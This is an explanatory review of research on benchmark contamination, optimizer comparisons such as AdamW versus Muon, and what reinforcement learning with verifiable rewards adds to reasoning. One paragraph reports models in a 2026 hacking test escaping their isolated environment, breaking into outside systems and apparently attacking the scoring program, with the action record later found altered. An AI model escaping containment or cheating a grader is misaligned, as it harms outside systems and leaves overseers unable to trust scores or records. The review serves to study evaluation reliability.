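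A low overlap doesn't rule out an inflated score either. The search finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded questions, which can help a model just as much. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. GSM8K's overlap with DCLM-baseline was only 0.2%, yet some models had clear gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Those models trained on other data, though, which may have included sets of mathematics problems collected for training.

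### Training on the test deliberately

A direct way to measure how much contamination inflates scores is to contaminate a model on purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with six mathematics and science tests in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained models on worked solutions written by a stronger model. For some models, the training data included solutions to half of the questions in each test, and for others it did not.

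Training Qwen2.5-7B without the test questions raised its average score by about 11 points, to 38.4%. Including the test questions raised it by another 8.8 points, to 47.2%. This extra gain, the effect of contamination, ranged from 6.5 to 11.7 points across the six tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect averaged 7.4 points. The true effect on Qwen could be larger, since the original training of Qwen models may already have included some mathematics tests.

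These numbers come from a severe case. The models saw full worked solutions late in training, which should affect them much more than a stray copy of a question on a web page would. The numbers are therefore a better guide to what a dishonest or careless developer could gain than to the effect of accidental overlap.

Wang and colleagues also tried ten methods of detecting the contamination. They measured how often each method ranked a question the model had trained on above one it hadn't, so guessing would score 50%. Several methods that use only the probability the model assigns to its own answers scored about 73%. The best method scored 89%, but it assumes that the investigator knows what kind of data the model trained on.

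Every detection method did worse after a short period of reinforcement learning, even when this later training used no test questions, and the decline continued with more training. Scores stayed inflated, however. After the same clean reinforcement learning, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6% and the uncontaminated one 40.5%.

As a final training step, the team then contaminated models that could already reason well. Almost every detection method did little better than guessing on these models. The methods look for questions on which a model is unusually confident, but these models had also become more confident on the half of the questions they had never seen, because what they learned from the test questions carried over to similar ones. That left little difference in confidence to detect. Finding no contamination with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning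 model hasn't trained on a test.

### SWE-bench Verified and answers found during a test

In 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, to measure the progress of leading models. Its two main reasons were that many of the problems models still failed had faulty tests, which rejected working solutions, and that leading models could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory.

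Faulty tests lower the scores and memorised fixes raise them, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for both. The two problems can also interact. If a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over a more capable model that doesn't.

Xu and colleagues' search would have given little warning of this. Of the 500 SWE-bench problems they checked, they found none in DCLM-baseline and only one in each of two web crawls from 2025. They searched web text for the problem descriptions, but the fixes are in public code repositories.

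An agent, meaning a model that uses tools and runs commands, may also find an answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues count this as one of five types of contamination, which they distinguish by what information reaches the model.

| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any form | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The published material behind the question | Check the sources, or write questions that combine several |
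| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Ask about events still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the questions | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolate the test and read the record of what the model did |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination, and that protection ends once someone posts the answers where an agent with web access can find them. Some answers are also inside the test environment. In coding tests, the project's version history may contain the later change that fixed the bug, and Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that scores fall when testers block access to that history.

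Isolating models during a test can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the break-in had reached an answer key. Independent investigators concluded that the attack had targeted the scoring program, which would make it an attempt to cheat the grader rather than contamination. They also found that the record of the models' actions had been altered, so reading such a record isn't always enough to establish what a model did. Testers had relaxed some safeguards for these runs, and one incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

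Acquired contamination can differ between two runs of the same model on the same test. A test's developers therefore can't certify in advance that scores on it will be free of contamination, and whoever reports a score has to record what the model could access and what it did. Angulo and colleagues proposed a standard form for this and asked two outside coders to apply their categories to 41 documents, including developers' publications and evaluation papers. No document addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed, mostly about when a category applied, and agreement on acquired contamination fell below the threshold the team had set in advance. The categories probably need clearer rules before anyone can use such disclosures to compare scores.

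## Whether new optimizers beat AdamW

An optimizer is the procedure for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most language models train with AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements and reported that some need only half as much data to reach the same loss. More carefully tuned comparisons mostly find a smaller advantage, about 10% to 40% for the best methods. Their results differ on whether this advantage shrinks as models grow, which matters because most of the money is spent on large models.

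### How AdamW and Muon work

For each batch, training computes a gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter w against its gradient g, so w becomes w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. This works poorly when gradients differ greatly in size between parameters. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 10, the second parameter moves 10,000 times as far.

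AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Leaving out a correction for the first few updates, the rule is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/(√v + ε).

Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient, so both parameters in the example move by about η. Methods that rescale updates in this way are called adaptive. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. With η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks the parameters by 0.08% per update. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) estimates that the two averages take up about 8 GB of memory per billion parameters.

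AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters in a language model belong to large matrices. Muon, a newer optimizer, uses the matrix structure. A matrix of averaged gradients is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths, and Muon keeps the patterns but makes them equally strong. In symbols, it replaces UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ. Five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate this well enough in practice. Muon leaves the embedding table and the output layer to AdamW. Soap and Kron are other matrix-based methods.

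### How to measure a speedup

The usual measure of a new optimizer is its speedup, the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the new optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. AdamW's runs rarely end at exactly the target loss, so *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve to AdamW's losses at each model size and read the number of tokens off it.

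This measure turns small differences in loss into large speedups. In their experiments, a model with 520 million parameters trained on 85 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.913 with AdamW and 2.900 with Muon. The difference is less than half a percent, but it corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3 times, because AdamW's loss had fallen by only 0.045 when the data last doubled. A small mistake in tuning AdamW can therefore make another optimizer look much faster.

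Token counts also leave out the extra arithmetic in each update. Good implementations of matrix-based methods keep this below 10%, which is small compared with a 1.4x speedup but could cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

### An earlier dispute about tuning

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared plain gradient descent with adaptive methods, including Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. The paper found, using one image task and three language tasks, that models trained with adaptive methods did worse on new data, sometimes despite a lower training loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best adaptive method misclassified 9.60% of the test images, compared with 7.65% for gradient descent.

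They also constructed an example to show how this can happen. Each data point has one feature equal to its label y (+1 or −1), two features that are always 1, and several that occur in no other data point. The adaptive methods they analysed give the first three features the same weight, τ. A new data point's unique features don't affect its score, which is τ(y + 2). This is positive for both labels, so the model puts every new point in the same class. Gradient descent gives the informative feature more weight and classifies new points correctly, as long as the training classes aren't too unbalanced.

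In 2019, Choi and colleagues argued that rankings like this one depend on which hyperparameters the experimenters search, and showed that changing the search could produce results that contradict published ones. One of their arguments was that some optimizers contain others as special cases. The constant ε in Adam's rule is normally tiny and only prevents division by zero. But if ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every parameter, and the update becomes roughly (η/ε)m. This is gradient descent with momentum, which follows a running average of gradients. For example, Adam with ε = 1,000 and η = 100 behaves much like momentum with a learning rate of 0.1. An unlimited search over Adam's settings would include this case, so a fully tuned Adam can't do worse than momentum.

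Wilson and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its decay but left ε at its default, so their search could not reach the large values of ε at which Adam behaves much like momentum. Their results suggest this mattered. On CIFAR-10 they chose settings by training loss, yet momentum beat every adaptive method on the training images as well as the test images. A fully tuned Adam should at least have matched momentum on the training images.

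The inclusion argument guarantees a good result only on the quantity the experimenter tunes for. Adam tuned for training loss could still do worse on new data. The argument also assumes unlimited tuning trials, and an optimizer that needs thousands of trials to match a simpler one isn't much use. Wilson and colleagues gave reasonable evidence about Adam as people then tuned it, but not about how well it could perform with the best tuning.

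*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) later compared fifteen optimizers in more than 50,000 runs. According to Wen and colleagues, this benchmark showed that the best optimizer depends on the problem and that unequal tuning can account for most claimed speedups. The inclusion argument doesn't apply to AdamW and Muon because neither is a special case of the other, so they have to be compared by experiment.

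### Equal tuning for eleven optimizers

When the first version of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* appeared in 2025, researchers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for several new optimizers. Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives on Llama-style models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models at one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

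For each optimizer, the researchers started near its inventors' published settings and changed one setting at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, continuing in each until no change helped by that much. The best values of some settings changed with scale, so the researchers retuned only those settings in six more combinations. They then fitted a formula to predict the best values for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search of every optimizer's settings would have required too much compute.

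Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers. On the 300-million-parameter model, a longer warmup and a smaller batch also lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Muon's loss was 3.224, so without those two changes its lead would have looked almost twice as large.

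Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because even optimizers with fairly similar update rules can need different settings. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion.

After tuning, the highest speedup over AdamW was about 1.4x. On models of up to 520 million parameters, every matrix-based method beat every method that treats parameters separately. The table gives the final losses for AdamW and Muon.

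| Model size | AdamW, 20 tokens per parameter | Muon, 20 tokens per parameter | AdamW, 160 tokens per parameter | Muon, 160 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.262 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 3.264 | 3.224 | 3.043 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 3.110 | 3.073 | 2.913 | 2.900 |

Muon's lead over AdamW in loss narrows with more data, but its speedup does not shrink, because AdamW needs more and more tokens for each further drop in loss. Wen and colleagues found that the speedups of Muon, Soap and Kron grew with the amount of data. The speedups of Soap and Kron grew more, and both optimizers overtook Muon at about 160 tokens per parameter. This matters to developers who train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

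The speedup of the matrix-based methods shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon was no longer clearly faster than Nesterov AdamW, a small variation on AdamW. Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

The figure of 1.1 is less certain than the figures for smaller models. A speedup of 1.1 on the longest of these runs corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.005, according to the curve Wen and colleagues fitted to AdamW. They checked their predicted settings for AdamW against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and the shortest training length, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They don't report the same check for Muon. If Muon's predicted settings raised its loss by 0.003, its true speedup would be about 1.17.

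Their forecast for larger models is weaker still. They fitted a scaling law to each optimizer and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The difference calculated from the fitted constants is about 0.002, smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon).

### Rankings before the end of training

Comparing optimizers partway through training takes less compute than training to the end, but the optimizer that is ahead at that point may not finish ahead. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate declined.

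One explanation compares the loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. An optimizer taking large steps bounces between the sides, which keeps its loss high, but it also moves further down the valley. An optimizer taking small steps stays near the floor and has a lower loss for most of the run. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing stops, and the optimizer that took large steps settles at a lower point. Weight decay has this effect in practice, as a run with it starts out with a higher loss than a run without it on the same learning-rate schedule, but finishes with a lower one.

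### Replacing weight decay with Hyperball

In June 2026, Wen, Dang and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, proposed a way to preserve Muon's advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* argues that weight decay mainly controls how fast a weight matrix changes direction, meaning the proportions among its entries. Direction matters far more than overall scale because modern language models rescale the signals between layers to a standard size, so multiplying a whole matrix by a constant hardly changes the output.

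Let R be the length of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and U the length of an update before multiplication by η. One update turns the matrix by an angle of about ηU/R. If successive updates point in random directions, each one adds about η²U² to R², while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². The two effects balance when

R² = ηU²/(2λ),

and the angle is then √(2ηλ). The full theory also allows for correlations between successive updates, but the angle still depends mainly on the product ηλ. In effect, λ is a second learning rate. As a test, the team trained one model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The products are equal, and the two loss curves nearly overlapped, although the weights they measured were about twice as large in the second run.

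Hyperball removes this indirect control. It fixes R at its starting value, makes every update exactly ηR long, and rescales the matrix to length R afterwards. Each update therefore turns the matrix by about η, whatever the model's size, and there is no weight decay to tune. Hyperball works with any underlying optimizer, but it applies only to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. Embeddings and a few other parameters train with ordinary Adam.

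On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew with the length of training. The paper's introduction describes the 20 to 30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the experiments use AdamW as the baseline, so the gain over Muon with weight decay is roughly 10 to 20%.

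The shrinking advantage in the first paper therefore depended partly on how it handled weight decay. It treated weight decay as a setting to retune with scale for AdamW, but for Muon it carried over values chosen on small models. It did adjust Muon's learning rate, which also changes ηλ, so the rate at which the matrices turned wasn't completely fixed. Hyperball also makes the learning rate easier to carry over. Across large changes in depth or width, the best learning rate moved by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. Some of the speedup at 1.2 billion parameters may come from this smaller shift.

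The sequel's other evidence is mixed. On a public benchmark that counts the updates needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, Hyperball cut Adam's total from 5,625 to 4,875, but Muon needed 3,325 with or without Hyperball. In a larger test, a model with 8 billion parameters ended with a loss 0.04 lower under Muon with Hyperball than under AdamW, but the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand. On the first paper's curve, a gap that large would correspond to a more than twofold speedup, so the AdamW run was probably poorly tuned, though the two papers used somewhat different models.

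### Other evidence on Muon at scale

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, make the strongest case for Muon with ordinary weight decay. They found speedups of about 1.4 times over AdamW baselines they describe as well tuned. The speedups held for Muon, Soap and a related method, Shampoo, in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

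Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for model width so that each update would change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For Adam, this means dividing the learning rate by the width. Muon already standardizes the strength of its updates, so its learning rate depends only on the ratio of a matrix's two dimensions and stays the same if both double. A researcher who applied Adam's rule to Muon would make its learning rate too small on wide models. Qiu and colleagues also reduced the amount that weight decay shrinks the weights per update, in inverse proportion to width. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the speedups over AdamW quickly disappeared as the models grew.

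They hypothesize that poor scaling of this kind is the main reason published results conflict. The Hyperball results fit this hypothesis, since both teams found a larger speedup above a billion parameters after changing how the settings scale, but the data and models also differed between the studies. A more direct test would be to tune Muon's weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters in the setup of the first *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* paper and see whether the speedup rises above 1.1.

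Scaling rules don't work perfectly for Muon. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), settings carried over from small models did noticeably worse than the best settings for larger ones, although Muon's overall advantage made up for the difference. In another experiment, with GPT-2 models, the best learning rate also changed with width, but carrying over the rate from a smaller model hurt performance only slightly.

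Some studies report speedups above 1.4. Liu and colleagues, who developed a large-scale version of Muon, found a speedup of about 2 between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. *Muon* (2025), a separate study, found that the optimizer needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute and that the saving grew slightly with model size. Both studies matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's so that the two optimizers could share settings. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a shared setting can be far from the best one for AdamW, and Qiu and colleagues consider this way of matching incorrect for Muon as well. These studies are decent evidence that Muon keeps its lead as models grow, but the factor of 2 is probably due in part to a weak AdamW baseline.

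On small models, Muon still reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW after tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of model size and data, and Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower on models with 60 million parameters. But as the title indicates, which optimizer does better after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) depends on the amount of pretraining data, so a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better final model.

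In a 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that two methods that treat parameters separately, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. Semenov's team tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favour methods that do more averaging. Semenov's team also trained larger models with batches of a million tokens, but used lower learning rates than Wen's team found best. Wen and colleagues describe their investigation of the discrepancy as initial. If they are right, the best optimizer depends partly on the hardware, because small batches run efficiently on a few chips but not on hundreds.

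Developers have used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Muon is therefore stable enough for very large models, but measuring how much compute it saved would require a second run of similar size with an equally well-tuned AdamW.

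## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by having it attempt problems whose answers a program can check and making the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It greatly raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, but several studies from 2025 made it unclear what the higher scores mean. Some models improved almost as much when the rewards were random. Other gains shrank when researchers tested the starting model properly. Starting models also often solved as many problems as the trained ones when both had hundreds of attempts at each problem.

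### How the training works

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say 16, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

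GRPO also has a safeguard called clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the attempt, clipping removes any push to move it further in the same direction.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

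| Reward | Which attempts earn it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers can still carry some information, since many of those answers are close to the right ones. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry none, even if most of the rewarded attempts are right, because then most of the penalised ones are right too.

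The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training cutoff, correct rewards helped clearly more than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

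Shao and colleagues attributed part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often while solving problems, though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

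Experiments on the habit support this. Making the model begin every answer with a promise to use Python raised its score to 64.4% without training. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The gain from format rewards disappeared when the team gave them only to answers without code. But the incorrect reward worked just as well on MATH-500 with code excluded, so the model must have had other useful habits that training could strengthen.

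### Why a random reward isn't neutral

Rewards assigned by coin toss push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel. Clipping prevents this by removing the upward pushes above an upper limit and the downward pushes below a lower one. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and random drift can easily reach either. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, this token never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only give it a net upward push. On average, the model therefore becomes more likely to produce the outputs it was already likely to produce.

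When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because runs without clipping varied a great deal with the random seed and sometimes improved by chance, and two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with equal rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model had favoured at the start, while REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, did not.

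### Whether Qwen had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards worked because MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. They showed models the first 60% of each question and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6%, often without having seen what the question asked. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test from May 2025, neither model reproduced the missing text for any question. Together, these results are strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500.

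Showing that contamination caused the gains is harder. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small, unstable changes, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that strong mathematical ability did not explain the gains on MATH-500.

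That conclusion is too strong, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 not only in being new. Their answers are long decimals that the model can rarely produce exactly, so the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one based on the size of the error. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as planning a solution in code, may not help much with these. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closer, and random rewards did produce only small gains there, but it has only 30 questions and is much harder. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen's accuracy held up when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling the answers.

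Both accounts rely on clipping, which Wu and colleagues think strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. The two teams agree that the algorithm amplifies whatever is already likely, but disagree about whether that was a way of solving problems or a set of memorised answers. For Qwen, it was probably some of both.

Later work has weakened the idea that the effect is specific to Qwen models or contaminated tests. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. offer an explanation of why random rewards can help beyond contaminated settings. They confirm that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but find that predictability alone isn't enough to improve them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo, Llama and Qwen models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In all three families, the results differed sharply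 depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues, a different team, likewise attribute conflicting results in this field to how well the model suits the task.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts and clipping settings. It cites one study that found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal. The least disputed point is that a random reward can raise a score without teaching the model anything. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in 2025. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they list clipping first among the explanations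 and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements." They now recommend training with a random reward as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

### Starting models that scored too low

Part of the puzzle comes from how the 49.4% was measured. Shao and colleagues used the official prompt for Qwen2.5-Math, which seems reasonable. But they also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowers the scores of Qwen base models, which had not learned to use it, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from the models getting used to the format.

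In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers. They found that most reported scores for their starting models well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated properly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Chandak and colleagues use a starting score of 64.3%, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%.

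Measured from a baseline of 64.3%, random rewards raise the model's score by 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards raise it by 14.2 points instead of 29.1. Format rewards lower it by about a point. Random rewards therefore provide less than half the benefit of correct rewards, rather than the almost three quarters they had seemed to provide.

However, these subtractions mix scores from two test setups. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that a better setup might raise the trained model's score too, so the gain could be larger than it looks. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should be tested in the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The criticism therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not how large the real gains are.

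A capable model can get a low starting score because the scoring program doesn't recognise its answer format or a length limit cuts it off, the same problems that distorted some of the GSM8K results. Reinforcement learning quickly teaches a model to use the expected format and finish within the limit. This helps anyone who needs answers in that form, but a few worked examples in the prompt can often achieve the same improvement without training.

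### Noise on small tests

The standardised score of 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the post. The study tested nine models under identical conditions and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. The seed determines which answer a model writes, and changing it alone shifted scores on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points.

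AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of it will differ by 10 points or more nearly half the time. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which reduces the spread somewhat, but a single run still can't support a claim of a five-point improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

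Other choices had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved one AIME 2024 score by 8 points. Some evaluations of the published models surveyed allowed about 3,000 tokens per answer, and others allowed 32,768.

With these factors controlled, reinforcement learning produced little or no statistically significant improvement in small models already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It improved base models such as Qwen2.5-Math more, but they often still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, carried over better to new tests.

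A weak baseline can also come from a fault in the training code. Some recent methods mix supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and their inventors reported that this works better than fine-tuning first and then applying reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many papers had compared their methods with a faulty version of this standard sequence. One of the two bugs, in the widely used training program DeepSpeed, silently skipped part of the data in each update. With the bugs fixed, the standard sequence outperformed the mixed methods. Unlike a badly chosen prompt, this kind of error affects every paper that relies on the same software, so agreement between those papers doesn't make their finding more trustworthy.

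### One attempt or many

All the scores so far come from one attempt at each problem, or from the average over several. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

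A model that solves more problems than another when each gets one attempt per problem can solve fewer when each gets 100. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, 40 hard ones and 10 that neither model can solve. The base model solves each easy problem 40% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the rate on easy problems to 80% and lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1%.

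| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.8% | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| Trained | 40.0% | 50.4% | 53.8% |

The trained model is almost twice as good as the base model for someone who asks once, but the base model is much better for someone who can ask 100 times and check the answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ones. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

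| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The results clearly show a large rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@256, but the evidence for a loss of coverage is weaker. After 150 steps, the trained model's coverage is slightly below the base model's on one test and slightly above it on the other, and three of the five other algorithms the team tried were marginally ahead of the base model on Omni-MATH. Coverage clearly declines only with longer training. The pass@1 gains are probably overstated, because the team gave the base model no worked examples and its answers were often badly formatted.

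Two findings suggest that the base models' success over hundreds of attempts was not just guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The reversal also appeared on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Contamination is harder to dismiss for the mathematics results, since most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wu and colleagues found signs that it had seen MATH-500 and AIME 2024. A remembered solution would help a base model most when it has many attempts. But Yue and colleagues also saw the reversal in a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B.

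On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, and the base model solved all of those plus four more. This doesn't prove that training adds nothing. "Solved" here means at least once in a large but limited number of attempts, so a problem can stop counting as solved because its success rate fell from 1% to 0.01%. And raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two would count as a new ability in practice, even if the base model could have found the solution eventually.

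### Evidence that training can go further

Researchers at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, training for many more steps expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but after thousands of steps progress slowed and sometimes reversed. The company's follow-up method, BroRL, has the model make more attempts at each problem during training.

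Yue and colleagues trained for only a few hundred steps, which may explain part of the difference in results. It can't explain all of it, because coverage in their runs fell as training went on. Something else must differ too, perhaps the choice of problems or the settings that keep a model's answers varied. They tested one such factor by making the trained model's output as random as the base model's, but this recovered only part of the lost coverage.

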